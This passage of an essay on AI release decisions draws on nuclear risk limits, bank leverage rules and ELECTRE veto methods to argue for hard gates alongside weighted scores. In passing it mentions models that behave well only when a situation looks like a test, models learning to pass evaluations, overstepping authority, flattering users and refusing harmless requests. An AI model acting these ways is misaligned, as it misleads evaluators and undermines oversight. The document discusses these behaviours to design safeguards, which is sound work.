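The other weakness is that the nuclear limits are for accidents. ONR doesn't use this framework for security, because it considers the actions of an "intelligent adversary" unsuitable for numerical estimates. Many of the worst dangers from AI involve such adversaries, and a model that behaves well only when its situation looks like a test raises the same difficulty. These limits probably suit a model's ordinary mistakes better than deliberate misuse.

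### Banking: a simple limit behind a complicated one

Bank regulators also use a simple rule to back up a weighted one. Both rules are based on a bank's capital (the money that can absorb its losses) divided by its assets. The *risk-weighted capital ratio* gives less weight to assets that seem safe, while the *leverage ratio* weights all assets equally.

Suppose a bank has £4 billion of capital and £200 billion of assets, which count as only £40 billion after risk weighting. Its risk-weighted ratio is a comfortable 10%, but its leverage ratio is only 2%, so a 2% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. A minimum leverage ratio stops a bank from relying entirely on risk weights that may be wrong. International rules agreed after the 2008 crisis require banks to meet minimums for both ratios.

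*Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), a Bank of England paper, tested which measures would have warned of that crisis. It covered 116 large banks in 25 countries, and 42 of the banks failed between 2007 and 2009. The Bank's researchers found the best cutoff for each measure, giving equal weight to the share of failing banks it caught and the share of surviving banks it wrongly flagged. The leverage ratio caught 74% of the failing banks and flagged 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The risk-weighted ratio was much less useful, with a gap of only about 22 points.

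The researchers also built a fast-and-frugal tree with four questions:

| Question, in order | Answer that ends the decision |
|---|---|
| Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? | yes: red flag |
| Is the bank's stock-market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? | yes: red flag |
| Is its funding from other institutions and markets below $177 billion? | yes: green flag |
| Are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits from ordinary customers? | yes: red flag; no: green flag |

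The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so the tree flags it at once. UBS looked healthy on the second and fourth questions, and a regression would have let those results offset the low leverage ratio. UBS later needed a large rescue. But none of the four questions covers risky mortgages, so the tree wrongly gives a green flag to the American bank Wachovia, whose losses on such loans helped bring it down.

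The tree caught 82% of the failing banks but wrongly flagged half of the survivors. The researchers also fitted statistically built trees and a regression to 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest. The two methods did about equally well: the regression was better when both used all four measures, and the trees were better when the third was left out. The study therefore doesn't show that gates predict failure better than weighing.

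It gives more direct support for combining them. In a simulation, the researchers calculated a bank's required capital from a model of its recent losses. After a few calm years, the model's capital requirement was too low. A simple floor under the model's risk estimate removed the shortfalls for all but the riskiest class of loans, where it cut them by about a third. In *The more the merrier?*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) applied threshold rules to data from before the same crisis. Their results mostly favour a small set of different measures over a single one.

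Even with data on 42 bank failures, and with ratios that every bank calculates in much the same way, the tree flagged about as many surviving banks as failed ones. AI developers have no comparable record. They have no failures from which to set a cutoff for mass-casualty attacks, and they change their tests as models improve.

In the banking data, the leverage ratio predicted failure less well among American banks, which already had to keep theirs above a minimum. A measure may become less informative once it is used as a gate, so a developer should keep some checks that its staff aren't trying to pass.

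### ELECTRE: a veto inside a comparison

The ELECTRE methods, which the French researcher Bernard Roy and his colleagues developed from the 1960s, help people choose between options that differ on many criteria. They treat each criterion as a voter whose votes are its weight. Option *a* counts as at least as good as option *b* if it meets two conditions:

- the criteria on which *a* is at least as good as *b* hold a large enough share of the total weight
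- on no criterion *j* is *a* worse than *b* by more than a *veto threshold* *v*ⱼ

For example, a new model might be at least as good as the current one on four of five equally weighted checks, which gives it 80% of the votes when the developer requires 75%. But on deception, the new model scores 0.40 and the current one 0.83. If the veto threshold for deception is 0.30, the gap of 0.43 blocks the new model, no matter how far ahead it is on the other four checks.

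Unlike a gate, this veto depends on the gap between two options rather than on a fixed standard. If the current model scored 0.60 on deception, the gap would be only 0.20, and the new model would win. A developer could then release a series of models, each 0.20 worse than the last, without triggering the veto. The developer can avoid this by using ELECTRE TRI, a version of the method that compares every model with a fixed profile, such as 0.80 on each check.

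Another version, ELECTRE III, makes the veto gradual. Suppose opposition on deception starts to build at a gap of 0.10 and becomes a full veto at 0.30. With 80% of the votes, the new model keeps its support of 0.80 up to a gap of 0.26. Its support then falls to 0.40 at a gap of 0.28 and to zero at 0.30. Testers have less to gain from nudging a result past a threshold if crossing it doesn't settle the outcome.

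ELECTRE helps people structure a decision, but it provides no evidence about risk. Its thresholds express what the decision-makers are willing to accept, so no record of past failures can show that the thresholds are correct. Planners who use such a method to choose a route for a road can measure its cost and length directly, while an AI developer's scores are only indirect signs of harm. A noisy test can trigger a veto in ELECTRE as easily as it can fail a gate.

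### Which checks should have a veto

The case for giving a check a veto is strong if the harm it guards against is severe or irreversible, the test is reliable, and the developer could not repair the damage later. The table applies these criteria to five checks. Others could reasonably classify some of them differently.

| Check | Severe or irreversible harm | Reliable test | Chance to repair after release | Role |
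|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against biological weapons | yes | partly | very little | veto |
| Leaks of passwords and personal data | often | yes | little | veto |
| Going beyond its task without permission | sometimes | partly | depends on supervision | veto if the model works unsupervised, otherwise review |
| Flattering users | occasionally | partly | usually good | review |
| Refusing harmless requests | rarely | yes | good | weigh |

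The chance of repairing the harm depends on how the model is released as well as on the danger. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on the company's own computers. A developer that lets people download a model can't take it back, so it should treat more of its checks as ones that block release if failed.

The criteria conflict when the harm is severe but the test is poor, as is often the case in biology. A test that nearly every model fails shouldn't be enough to block a release, however severe the harm. But if the danger is only one part of a weighted score, unrelated results can offset it. The developer can instead decide whether to block the release based on an overall judgement of that danger, using several tests and expert opinion. It can also respond to a doubtful result with something less drastic than cancellation, as Anthropic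 did when it released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards.

Doubt can also count directly against a model. For decisions about single requests, Eslamimehr combines the expected harm with the worst possible harm:

risk = (1 − ε) × expected harm + ε × worst harm

Here ε (epsilon) is the allowance for error in the estimate. If the expected harm is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the allowance is 2%, the risk is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.03. This allowance nearly triples the figure that has to stay under the ceiling. Developers could use the same formula for releases, but they would have little evidence for choosing the allowance.

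### What a failed gate can lead to

A failed gate has to stop the release as proposed, but the developer can then propose a different one.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the model and test it again | the developer understands the cause | the model learns to pass the test |
| Limit who has access | the danger depends on who uses the model | trusted users leak or misuse it |
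| Add safeguards | the safeguards address the same danger | all the safeguards fail together |
| Refuse release | no other response brings the risk within the limit | people keep using an older model that may be worse |

If a model oversteps its authority no matter who is using it, limiting access to trusted customers reduces the number of incidents but doesn't fix the fault. Filters on questions about pathogens don't help with this fault either. The developer could remove the tools the model uses to do damage, or require a person to approve its actions.

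Adding safeguards can help less than it seems to. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and fail independently, together they miss only 1%. But if there is a 5% chance of a shared weakness that defeats both, Eslamimehr's formula allows a miss rate of up to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. A third filter of the same kind lowers that limit only to about 5.1%. A developer in this position should look for a different kind of protection before adding another filter.

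A temporary measure also needs an end date. The draft nuclear principles accept periods of higher risk if the operator justifies them, but warn inspectors about operators who keep extending the period because they haven't finished the work. A developer might similarly release a model to a small group while it repairs a fault, and then let the group grow. SAGE's approvals expire, which would force someone to decide again. If problems appear after release, SAGE can also lower usage limits, turn off tools, switch users to an approved fallback or restore an earlier version.

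If every available option fails, the developer must still choose one, since withdrawing the current model may also cause harm. SAGE's rule for this problem, when answering a single request, is to choose the least dangerous permitted option without raising the ceiling. For a release, that might mean keeping the current model with tighter limits. The next model must still meet the minimum.

### Moving the argument to the choice of gates

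A critic could object that under a two-stage rule, people would argue about which checks are gates and where to set the minimums instead of arguing about weights. These choices would matter more, because high scores on other checks can't make up for a failed gate. In the SAGE data, lowering the ceiling from 0.034 to zero removed half the models, while replacing the weighted score with the 0.034 ceiling changed nothing.

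There is a dispute of this kind in nuclear regulation. ONR (2026) proposed raising the level below which inspectors stop asking for improvements. For people living near a site, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts of radiation a year in normal operation. ONR calls the new values more proportionate. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) promised an expert panel to review how regulators interpret tolerable risk. According to NEI Magazine, the review had recommended that the government, not individual regulators, set the national standard. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) scheduled the final text for December 2026.

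The objection is correct that people will still disagree, but the new dispute is easier to have honestly. People can settle the gates before they know which model will fail, so they argue about a danger rather than a product that is ready to launch. The question is also clearer, because most people can form a view on whether any amount of usefulness would justify releasing a model that helps someone make a pathogen, while few could say whether biology should have a weight of 0.20 or 0.25. If a developer later lowers a published minimum, everyone can see the change.

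This reply is weaker when the developer sets its own gates, because its staff can often guess how the next model will score. If they expect 0.75, they can propose a minimum of 0.70. The nuclear limits are harder to manipulate this way because the operators don't set them. The 2026 draft keeps the upper boundaries that British safety officials published in 2001 for the risk of death to an individual worker or member of the public. An AI developer could get some of the same protection by having its board or an outside body approve the gates well before testing begins.

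A developer can also leave out a gate it later turns out to need, as OpenAI did with flattery before the GPT-4o update. AGO's "review" role is a partial remedy. If a tester's concern doesn't fit any existing gate, the developer can send it to a person with the authority to delay the release, so that good scores on other criteria don't automatically outweigh it.
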